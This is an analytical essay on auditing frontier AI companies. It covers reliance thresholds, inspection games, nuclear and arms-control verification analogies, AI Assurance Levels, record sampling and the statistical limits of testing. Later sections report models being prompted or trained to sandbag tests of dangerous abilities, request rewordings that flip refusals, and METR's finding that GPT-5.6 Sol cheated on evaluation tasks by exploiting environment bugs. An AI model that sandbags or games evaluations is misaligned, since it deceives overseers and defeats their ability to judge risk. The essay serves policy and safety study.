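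The hospital can also reduce L by requiring doctors to check every allergy and drug dose in a summary against the record, so that a hidden fault in the model does less harm. If this rule cut the loss from 100 times the gain to 20 times, the hospital could rely on the model after one good audit. The rule may well be cheaper than a third audit.

The threshold is based on average outcomes, which suits a hospital that makes many such decisions and can recover from the bad ones. Averages are a poorer guide to irreversible losses, because there may be no later decisions to make up for them. The calculation also has to include everyone's losses. If thieves steal a model because the developer lied about its security, most of the harm may fall on people who never used the model, so a hospital that counts only its own losses will accept too much risk.

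### Whether cheating pays

So far the chance of a violation has been a fixed number, but a company that expects an audit may behave better because of it. Suppose that a violation would earn the developer a gain B, and that if someone finds out, the developer pays a penalty F. With a detection probability of d, cheating does not pay when

d × F > B

If skipping a set of safety tests saved the developer $10 million and the chance of detection were 70 percent, the penalty would have to exceed about $14 million to make skipping them unprofitable on average. At 30 percent it would have to exceed about $33 million, and at 5 percent, $200 million. The penalty can include lost customers and a damaged reputation as well as fines.

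Better detection therefore helps the hospital before the audit as well as after it. If the prospect of the stronger audit led some developers to comply, and the prior chance of a violation fell from 10 percent to 5, the chance remaining after a clean report would be 1.6 percent instead of 3.4. The size of this effect in practice is hard to estimate. The IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear sites, expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect violations, but calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its glossary of safeguards terms. Penalties also cannot deter violations that a developer does not know it is committing.

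For checking to deter violations, someone also has to penalize the violations it detects. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), the US State Department declared Russia in violation in its reports for each year from 2014 to 2017. Russia did not return to compliance, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. The deterrence condition must therefore include the chance that detection leads to a penalty. If that chance is one in two, the penalty has to be twice as large as it would be if detection always led to one.

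Checking may also deter some violations but not others. *Verification*, Allan Krass's 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concluded that verification deters secret violations big enough to matter militarily. It does little to stop a government from reading an ambiguous clause in its own favour, or from exceeding a limit slightly to see how the other side reacts. *The Verification Issue*, published in the same decade by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argued that checks had not deterred the Soviet Union and that many Soviet violations were significant. It cited the SS-25 missile as a breach of the SALT II agreement. The Soviet government maintained that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile, so the case could equally illustrate Krass's point about ambiguous clauses. AI developers write their own safety commitments,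 often in loose language, which gives them plenty of room to interpret those commitments in their own favour.

### Why some cheating survives inspection

Game theorists have found a difficulty with the idea that an inspector can end cheating by checking often enough, which the deterrence condition seems to imply. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces their models to work by Melvin Dresher in 1962 and Harold Kuhn in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union needed ways to monitor arms agreements. Rudolf Avenhaus and others later extended the models and applied them to other kinds of checking, such as tax inspection and auditing.

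*A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) sets out the simplest version of the game, with an employer and a worker. The employer pays a wage w unless an inspection catches the worker shirking. Doing the work takes effort worth g to the worker, and each inspection costs the employer h. Suppose w is 100, g is 20 and h is 10.

If the worker never shirked, the employer would stop paying for inspections, and the worker could then shirk and still be paid. If the worker always shirked, the employer would always inspect, and shirking would earn no wage. When both act rationally, the only stable outcome is a mix. The employer inspects with probability g/w, here 20 percent, which makes working and shirking equally attractive to the worker. The worker shirks with probability h/w, here 10 percent, which makes inspections just worth their cost.

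The worker's rate of shirking depends on the cost of inspections, not on how unpleasant the work is. If the work became more unpleasant, the employer would inspect more often and the worker would shirk as often as before. For AI, this means that more expensive audits lead to more cheating, even if developers are no more tempted to cheat.

Real inspections also make mistakes, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games that allow for both false alarms and missed violations. If the employer's inspections catch only 70 percent of shirkers, the employer has to inspect 29 percent of the time, and the worker shirks 14 percent of the time. At 30 percent detection, these figures rise to 67 and 33 percent. Below 20 percent, shirking would be profitable even under constant inspection.

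The inspector can do better by committing in advance to a random inspection schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies Dresher's original problem, in which an inspector must spread a few visits over a longer period, and the other party can count the visits and choose when to break the rules. If the inspector can commit to a schedule with the right frequencies, the inspected party obeys the law as long as any inspections remain. For example, if the employer announced inspections on a random 21 percent of days and kept to that, the worker would always be slightly better off working than shirking.

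Sticking to the schedule is the hard part, because after several clean years each further inspection looks like a waste of money and the budget is easy to cut. A developer's voluntary agreement with an evaluator is a weak commitment because either side can let it lapse. A legal duty to undergo audits at random times would be stronger. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), on-site inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided, and the verification expert John Russell pointed out at the time that the treaty would have to survive without them. The United States became aware of a Russian compliance problem after 2010. The order of events fits the theory, though a single case cannot show that continued inspections would have kept Russia compliant.

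### When the inspector also has interests

In the inspection game, the employer saves money by catching a shirker, but a regulator or an audit firm may gain nothing by catching a developer who breaks the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with three populations. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to bear the extra cost of making it safe, and regulators decide whether to bear the cost of enforcing the rules. Members of each population tend to copy peers who are doing better, so the model does not assume that anyone is perfectly rational or well informed.

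As derived earlier, users gain by adopting AI only while the share of unsafe developers is below G/(G + L). The earlier results also show that developers gain by complying only when the penalty, multiplied by the share of users who adopt and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety.

The outcome then depends on the regulators, who never enforce the rules in the basic version of the model. They receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce, and enforcement only adds to their costs. Heavier penalties for developers make no difference because nobody imposes them. Users adopt unsafe AI if it is still better for them than no AI, and adopt none if it is harmful on balance.

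Alalawi and colleagues then let governments reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This helps, but regulators gain little from enforcing when there are few offenders to catch. With the costs and rewards in their simulations, and with all users adopting, enforcement is worthwhile for regulators only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. This can create an endless cycle in which regulators enforce, developers become safer, regulators enforce less, and developers become unsafe again.

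The better remedy in the model is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. A lax regulator then loses its funding, so it has a reason to enforce even when every developer is complying. This produced safe development and wide adoption when regulation cost 0.5 units against funding of 4, but not when it cost 5, more than the funding. Where unsafe AI would still have been worth having, these selective users could end up with less AI than before.

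The model gives each party only a few choices and, as Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out much of the race between AI companies. Its most generous assumption is that everyone knows which regulators do their job. The hospital does not know this, and finding out may be as hard as judging the developer. The model is therefore much more useful for showing which incentives have to be in place than for predicting what any actual regulator will do.

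Later work varies the set-up. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has large language models play the game, with and without users who take regulators' reputations into account. *Trust or Check?* (2026) defines trust as checking a partner less often, much as Ferrario does, and follows users and AI companies through repeated encounters. It finds that low monitoring costs matter for encouraging companies to build trustworthy systems and helping users trust them to the right degree. Otherwise, companies can shift more and more risk on to their users. In the inspection game, too, cheating rises with the cost of a check.

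### Standards from accounting, arms control and nuclear safeguards

Other fields have acted on partial checks for decades, and each has had to decide how much is enough.

Financial auditors aim for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence short of certainty, that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to change readers' decisions. The term does not stand for a particular percentage. Brundage and colleagues point out that reviewers also offer a lower grade, "limited" assurance, and that aviation and nuclear power use the idea of reasonable assurance too. For AI, they would in effect choose the level by an informal version of the reliance threshold, weighing the cost of the audit against the harm from a wrong conclusion and asking for more assurance where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

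Arms control has the standard of "effective verification", which most accounts credit to Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan. According to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, from the debate over the INF Treaty, the United States wanted to be sure that the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way and, if it had, to find out "in time to respond as necessary". The standard deliberately tolerates violations too small to need a response, such as a few extra missiles that make no military difference. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) describes the same aim and adds that verification reduces the worst-case estimates military planners make about each other.

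The difficulty is agreeing on what is significant. In the last chapter of his book, Krass finds no general answer to how much verification is enough. According to the foreword, disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Arguments about AI audits are probably similar. People who want frontier development to stop are unlikely to find any audit sufficient, and people who oppose regulation may object to an audit whatever its quality.

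Nuclear safeguards have gone furthest in quantifying how much checking is enough. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) describes their formal objective as detecting in good time any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful uses, and deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into bomb components: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, for example, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Inspectors plan their samples to give a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion, and they keep false alarms to around 1 percent.

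The IAEA's sample-size formula is n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D is the number a state would have to tamper with to get a significant quantity, and β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing all of those. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four. Inspectors need to measure 11 containers for a 20 percent chance of picking at least one empty one, 32 for a 50 percent chance and 88 for a 90 percent chance. They must then recognise that something is wrong with the container, and the IAEA includes both steps in its detection probability. AI auditors may find the second step harder, because a worrying log entry is less obvious than an empty container.

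Safeguards have weaknesses too. The IAEA says it cannot provide absolute assurance, and its calculations cover only material it knows about. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement, which requires states to declare more and lets inspectors go to more places. Cochran argues that even the figures for known material are too lax. He cites a report from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that proposes cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

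### How well the comparisons carry over

The three standards depend on rough agreement about how likely cheating is, and no such agreement exists for AI. Financial auditors have examined many companies over many years, so they can estimate how often accounts turn out to be false. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and outsiders have not been examining them for long. Someone who starts with a 1 percent estimate that a developer is hiding a serious violation will lower it to 0.3 percent after a clean report from the stronger auditor. A critic who starts at 50 percent will still be at 24 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same report. If the loss from wrongly relying on the developer is 20 times the gain from rightly relying on it, the first person could have done so without any audit, while the critic would need three independent clean audits. Audits can settle such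 disagreements only if they are good enough, or numerous enough, to outweigh the difference in initial estimates.

AI also has no equivalent of the 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium. Experts differ by a factor of eight on how much plutonium matters, but physics limits the disagreement to some extent. Cotra complains that developers do not make standardised claims about risk, so auditors often have no agreed threshold to check against. A hospital can set its own, such as the share of summaries that may omit an allergy. It is much harder to say how large an undisclosed training run, or how serious a security lapse, must be to count as significant for the public.

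Verification is effective only if it leaves time to respond, and this may be the hardest requirement to carry over to frontier AI. If the hospital learns of a violation, it can stop using the model that day and go back to writing summaries by hand. But once thieves have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Checkers may also fall behind events inside the company, because an examination like METR's takes months and a developer may finish several new models in that time.

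Cochran makes the same criticism of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA aimed to detect the diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, although it estimated that a state could turn the metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. He argues that even detection within ten days would leave too little time for the agency's staff to write a report and for its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council. Where no inspection could give timely warning, he would forbid countries without nuclear weapons to hold the material or run the plants that make it, rather than just have inspectors visit more often. A milder version for AI would be to require that a check finish before certain steps are taken, such as giving a new model wide access to a company's internal systems. This would give the checkers the time they need, but it would slow development.

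## What audits of different depth can detect

The hospital's calculation depended on the detection probability, which depends on what auditors are allowed to see, how long they have and whether they look in the right place. Brundage and colleagues describe four depths of audit and list what each would miss. They also argue that most outside assessments have examined too small a part of the company.

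### Judging a company from one model

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most evaluators were testing models through the same interface as any customer. Few evaluators looked at how a company makes decisions about risk, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Evaluators who work this way can judge a model correctly and still be wrong about the company. This is the abstraction error, which means judging the whole from a part, and Brundage and colleagues describe four ways of making it.

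Developers run many models, including cheaper versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors who examine only the flagship may miss a riskier model. If the hospital has bought a cheaper version, it learns little about its own model from a good report on the flagship.

Auditors can test the right model in a different configuration from the one deployed. A model's behaviour depends on the standing instructions the company gives it, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and the rules that decide which of several models answers a question. The company can change any of these without changing the model, so the version auditors test may behave differently from the deployed version.

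A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm once engineers build it into an agent that uses tools for hours at a time. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies.

The last error concerns security. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring for misuse, but store its model weights carelessly. Thieves who copied the weights could run the model without any of those protections. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

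To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models and systems. Hardware matters partly because a company that cannot account for its own computing power either does not fully understand what it is doing or may be hiding something. Governance matters because auditors need to know who wrote a document, and under what pressure, to judge how far to believe it. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would leave out slower changes to society, so the hospital would have to check for itself whether its doctors were losing the skill of reading long records.

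Audits that cover more of a company are less precise. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who contributed to the proposal, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that more sources of variation affect the result as evaluators move from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together. "It's a mess," she said. An auditor might measure a model's error rate to within a point or two, but nobody can measure a company's safety culture that precisely. Auditors should report the narrow and broad findings separately, each with its own uncertainty, because a precise error rate doesn't help a hospital if it describes a different model from the one the hospital uses.

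### The four levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is. A very deep audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The table summarises the four levels, with costs and readiness as Brundage and colleagues judged them in January 2026. They do not state an assumption for AAL-4, so the one in the table is an inference from what they say such an audit would miss.

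| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information; the company's written statements | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Full internals of every model; training data; any process or decision; internal messages about safety | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice |
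| Methods | Auditors' own tests; limited attempts to defeat the safeguards; interviews with key staff | Re-running some of the company's tests; extensive attempts to defeat the safeguards; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; attacks on the verification tools themselves |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of results | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
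| Cannot detect | Abilities that only skilled probing reveals; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Auditors must assume | The company's statements are largely true | The sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The designers of the checks have foreseen the ways of cheating |
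| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness | Achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment | Infeasible; possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, auditors could run their own tests on the hospital's model and read the company's account of its medical safety test, but they would mostly have to take the company's word that the test took place as described. Some professions would not call this an audit. It can still be useful, because some faults are visible in the documents themselves. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was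 too small and the questions were badly framed.

An AAL-2 audit would help the hospital more. The auditors re-run a sample of the company's tests, so they could catch a company that ran a test four times and published only the best score. They also compare the statistical behaviour of the model they examined with that of the model in use, which deals with the hospital's worry that the two might differ.

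An AAL-2 audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors, so a clean report is weaker evidence of compliance than it would be if the audit could also detect deception. Suppose that of 1,000 developers, 80 are hiding a violation through carelessness and 20 through planned fraud. Auditors find 70 percent of the careless cases and none of the frauds, and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the innocent. They would issue 899 clean reports, including 24 to careless companies and 20 to fraudulent ones. A developer with a clean report would then have a 4.9 percent chance of hiding a violation, compared with 3.4 percent if the auditors also found 70 percent of the frauds. The chance of fraud would rise slightly, from 2 to 2.2 percent, because the audit would remove some careless and innocent companies from the pool but no fraudulent ones. If the hospital's loss were 20 times its gain,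 4.9 percent would be just too high for it to rely on the developer.

AAL-3 is designed to catch most fraud. By default, the auditors can see everything the company does. They stay for years, and their approval lapses automatically when something important changes. But Brundage and colleagues accept that a party who believed the company would take any chance to cheat would not rely on an AAL-3 audit where the stakes were very high. A rival government could reasonably take this attitude towards a company it regards as an instrument of an adversary.

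AAL-4 is meant for such readers. It is modelled on arms control and aims to detect violations before they do significant harm, even when a well-funded company is trying hard to hide them. The main obstacle is making sure that auditors have seen everything, because small acts can have large consequences, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The proposed remedies include rewards for whistleblowers and technical methods of accounting for computing power.

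Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They decline to say which level suits which use. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, but even $1 million would be a small sum if a thousand hospitals relied on the same report.

### What a sample of records can show

No auditor can read everything, so what an audit detects depends heavily on how auditors choose what to read. Suppose a developer's rules require a safety team to approve every release, including minor updates, and 2 percent of releases went out without approval. A record drawn at random has a 98 percent chance of showing a release that followed the rules, so the chance that all of n records do is 0.98^n. This is 5.03 percent for 148 records and 4.93 percent for 149, so an auditor needs 149 records for a 95 percent chance of seeing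 at least one violation. Sixty records would give her a 70 percent chance. These figures apply to a long list of releases. If there had been only 300, six of them unapproved, she would need 118 records for the same 95 percent chance, according to the IAEA's formula for nuclear inspections.

If all 149 records are in order, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate of violations is below 2 percent. This is good evidence about the company's usual practice, but weaker evidence about any single release. If one of 1,000 releases skipped its review, and that release was the dangerous one, a sample of 149 would include it only 15 percent of the time. Sampling therefore works much better for frequent, moderately serious faults than for rare catastrophic ones. To detect rare catastrophic faults, auditors do better to read the record of every major release.

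The calculation fails if the company chooses the records. With 1,000 releases and 20 violations, a dishonest company can hand over 149 of the 980 compliant files, and the auditor has no chance of finding a violation. An honest company can accidentally produce a similar result by sending its best-organised files, because staff who skipped the review probably also kept poor records.

Drawing records at random from the company's own list solves only part of the problem, because the list may be incomplete. If the list is complete, a random sample of 149 records has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the 20 violations. If the company has left 15 of the violations off the list, the chance falls to 56 percent. The auditor therefore has to check the list against other sources, such as public announcements, computing records or what staff remember.

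Brundage and colleagues mention random sampling of logs among the safeguards for the highest levels, but there seems little reason to reserve it for them. Random sampling takes little effort, and it would give AAL-2 auditors some grounds for assuming that their sample is representative, which they otherwise have to take on faith. Brundage and colleagues also say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw the unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. That rule would discourage companies from insisting on choosing the files.

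### How far inside the auditors need to go

The debate about auditors' access began with access to the models themselves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published by Stephen Casper and colleagues in 2024, argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity, so auditors can search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, look for hidden knowledge, or briefly retrain the model to see what it could do. The paper also calls for access to the code, documents, data and internal test results behind a model, which auditors could not get by questioning it. Grey-box access, which AAL-2 requires, lies between black-box and white-box access.

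Their argument has held up well, but developers have been slow to act on it. At the end of 2025, a few government institutes had seen models' written reasoning and some internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained rare. Even limited access had some value. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes found problems that developers then fixed.

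By 2026 the argument about audits had shifted from examining a model's internals to examining the company's internal practices. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 with Casper among its contributors, argues that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, which evaluators cannot see from outside. It recommends that embedded evaluators start with how the developer monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

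METR's assessment of Anthropic offers a small piece of evidence that inside access changes the findings. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had estimated in its published document for Haiku 5.5 that its progress had accelerated 1.7 times. METR's estimate on Anthropic's own index was 1.9 times, which METR said was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is well within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), so it does not prove much, but it is what one would expect if the released models lag behind the unreleased ones. Time inside the company also mattered. METR's understanding of what might slow progress over the next year changed several times during the assessment, and METR was still not confident in its conclusion on that point at the end. It might have reached a different view had it stopped after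 three weeks.

Deeper access also creates risks. Thieves can steal the weights from an auditor who has a copy, and a developer that can watch the auditors' tests can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on monitored company laptops or on the company's premises, in test environments that the developer cannot observe. Engineers have also tried protected hardware that lets an evaluator run private tests on a model without seeing the model itself. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken part in such trials, so far only with small systems not in commercial use.

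### The company's own auditors

The hospital probably has an internal audit department, as most public bodies, banks and listed companies do. Internal auditors are the organization's employees or contractors, but they report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they examine cannot easily suppress their findings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose the same arrangement for AI developers. A chief audit executive would draw up an audit plan based on where the risks lie, and the board would approve it.

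Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, delay releases, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. They also do not protect against the theft of weights. Governance audits are cheaper and their findings last longer, because facts such as who can overrule a safety committee stay the same for months or years. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining the three, so that auditors at one level may notice what those at another have missed.

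Internal auditors have permanent access to the company's information, unlike visiting auditors, but they are less independent. Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit is independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of what can happen when regulators let a company certify too much of its own work. The problem is worse where a founder dominates the company, since the founder may also dominate the board that approves the audit plan.

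Internal and outside auditors would work best together. Internal auditors could record violations as they happen and keep the complete list of releases that outside auditors sample from. Outside auditors could repeat some of the internal auditors' work to check its quality. The hospital should therefore treat a developer's having internal auditors as a good sign, and should also ask who checks their work.

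### Does auditing measure the right things?

The best-known criticism of auditing is *The Audit Society* (1997) by the accounting scholar Michael Power, written after audits had spread through British public life, from hospitals to universities. Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control but not the work itself. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit and producing files that reassure people whether or not anything has improved. He also argued that failed audits usually lead to more auditing.

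This could easily happen with AI. Brundage and colleagues give as an example of an AAL-2 finding that a company followed its release procedure, but staff might perfectly follow a worthless procedure. A whole-company audit is more exposed to this danger than a test of a single model, because so much of governance consists of documents. But auditors of AI can also test the system directly, by trying to break its safeguards or by running the tests again, and auditors of a university have no equivalent. Power's criticism would apply fully to an AI audit that consisted of interviews and checklists, but much less to one that spent most of its budget on attacking the system.

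In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill objected that the new forms of accountability relied on indicators that were easy to measure and control, even when they were poor measures of good work. She argued that professionals then worked to meet the indicators at the expense of their patients or pupils. She preferred what she called "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with relevant knowledge judge the substance of the work and leave professionals some room to govern themselves.

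Brundage and colleagues largely agree. They warn that auditors easily drift towards whatever is easiest to assess, and that companies will optimise for any number that becomes a target. They propose fixing the goals of an audit but letting auditors choose their methods and change direction as they learn. However, two expert auditors with that freedom may reach different verdicts, and a company could then seek out the more lenient one. They also propose tracking how often auditors agree when they see the same evidence, which would at least show how serious this problem is.

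*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) criticises technical verification, the cryptographic and statistical methods that let a company prove a specific claim without revealing its secrets. To make a claim provable, researchers must turn a messy governance question into something a computer can check. Paris and colleagues argue that researchers rely on unexamined assumptions to do this, which leaves loopholes for dishonest companies and leads people to trust the process too much. For example, a company might prove that a model intended for hospitals got a certain score on a test that has little to do with hospital work.

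This objection applies most strongly to AAL-3 and AAL-4, which depend on such proofs. Brundage and colleagues would combine the proofs with unannounced inspections, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers, and would pay independent teams to try to fool the technical checks. Paris and colleagues want better verification, using both technical and non-technical methods. The two sides are closer than the title of the criticism suggests, but they would probably still disagree about whether a valid proof of a narrow claim is a useful first step or a dangerous distraction. For the hospital, such a proof is useful as long as somebody has also asked whether the claim is the right one.

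### Where the assessments of late 2026 fall

Brundage and colleagues wrote their criteria before most of the current assessments began, so placing these assessments on their scale requires interpretation. Other readers might place some higher or lower.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered one month and four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The short duration suggests AAL-1, although METR studied the risks from the companies' internal use of agents, which an AAL-1 audit would normally leave out.

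METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic drew on training data and computing records, so it approached AAL-2 in length and access. But it mainly addressed one question, the pace of progress, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes METR as working from internal data the company provided. The assessment probably belongs between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

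The embedded evaluators come closest to AAL-2. The six METR staff inside Anthropic broadly have employee-level access, which the auditing proposal lists among the simpler routes to continuous monitoring. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive AI, will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The terms limit what the team may see. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. The pilot looks like AAL-2 in length and depth, but it covers only one kind of risk.

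None of these arrangements reaches AAL-3, which would require authority to examine anything, years of monitoring, and several audit organisations answerable to an outside body. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that even evaluators with good access may achieve little if their findings do not affect the company's decisions, a condition the scale largely leaves out. The existing assessments also concentrate on the dangers of powerful AI agents inside the companies that build them. A hospital that wants to know whether the model omits allergies from its summaries would not find the answer in any of them and would have to keep testing for that itself.

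## What testing cannot establish about an AI system

Suppose the hospital's doctors check 300 of the model's summaries and find no missing allergies. If the model omits an allergy with probability p each time, the chance of n summaries in a row without an omission is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 300, the hospital can say with 95 percent confidence that the model omits an allergy in fewer than 1 summary in 100. If it produces 500 summaries a day, an average of up to five a day could still be missing an allergy.

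After 10,000 trials without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion uses a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures daily, though the true number may be far lower, or zero. To show that the model fails less than once a day at that scale, a developer would need about three billion failure-free trials.

Aviation regulators have long faced the limits of testing. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. Testing alone could not confirm that rate, because it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Aviation engineers instead trace each part of the software back to a written requirement. They can do this because people wrote the software to meet those requirements, whereas a frontier model's behaviour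 comes from training.

### Why trials are rarely representative

The 3/n bound holds only if the test cases are random draws from the cases the model will meet in use. The hospital's old records probably contain few patients with rare conditions and none on drugs that came out last month. An overall score can also hide bad results for some patients, as it did with the skin cancer programs mentioned earlier. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, gives a similar example of a model that scored 93 percent across a range of office work but only 32 percent on reconciling statements, a task on which three other models scored more than 90 percent.

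A model's answer can also depend on how a request is presented. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to the format of a harmful request switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. Identical requests can get different answers too, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes tests that put the same requests to models many times. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few attempts, then rose and levelled off only after a moderate number of repeats. Testers who ask each question once will therefore tend to think a model safer than it is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in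 the number of failures to expect in use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes measuring how close each test query comes to producing a failure, as well as whether it does. The highest value found grows predictably with the number of queries, so testers can estimate the risk at scales too large to test directly. The forecast still depends on the test queries resembling real ones.

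A low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence that a model will resist people who are trying to misuse it. A criminal who wants dangerous instructions can try thousands of wordings, needs only one of them to work, and can share it with others.

### What evaluators manage to draw out

Another problem with testing for dangerous abilities is that evaluators can see only the abilities they manage to draw out. The difference between what a model can do and what its evaluators get it to do is called the elicitation gap. Because of this gap, a test score is a lower bound on the model's ability. That suits the hospital, which wants to know that the model can write a good summary, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to know that a model cannot help someone build a weapon.

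Measuring a model's full ability takes skilled work. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first test the model on a small set of practice tasks. They choose the software that gives it tools and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each of the main tasks and check whether it had enough computing budget to finish. A team that skipped these steps would probably get a lower score from the same model.

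Models can also underperform deliberately. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, cites research showing that people can prompt or train language models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on other tests. An evaluator who sees a low score must then decide whether the model lacks the ability, the test was poor, or the model underperformed deliberately.

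### When the tests run out

METR ran into several of these problems when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

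| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

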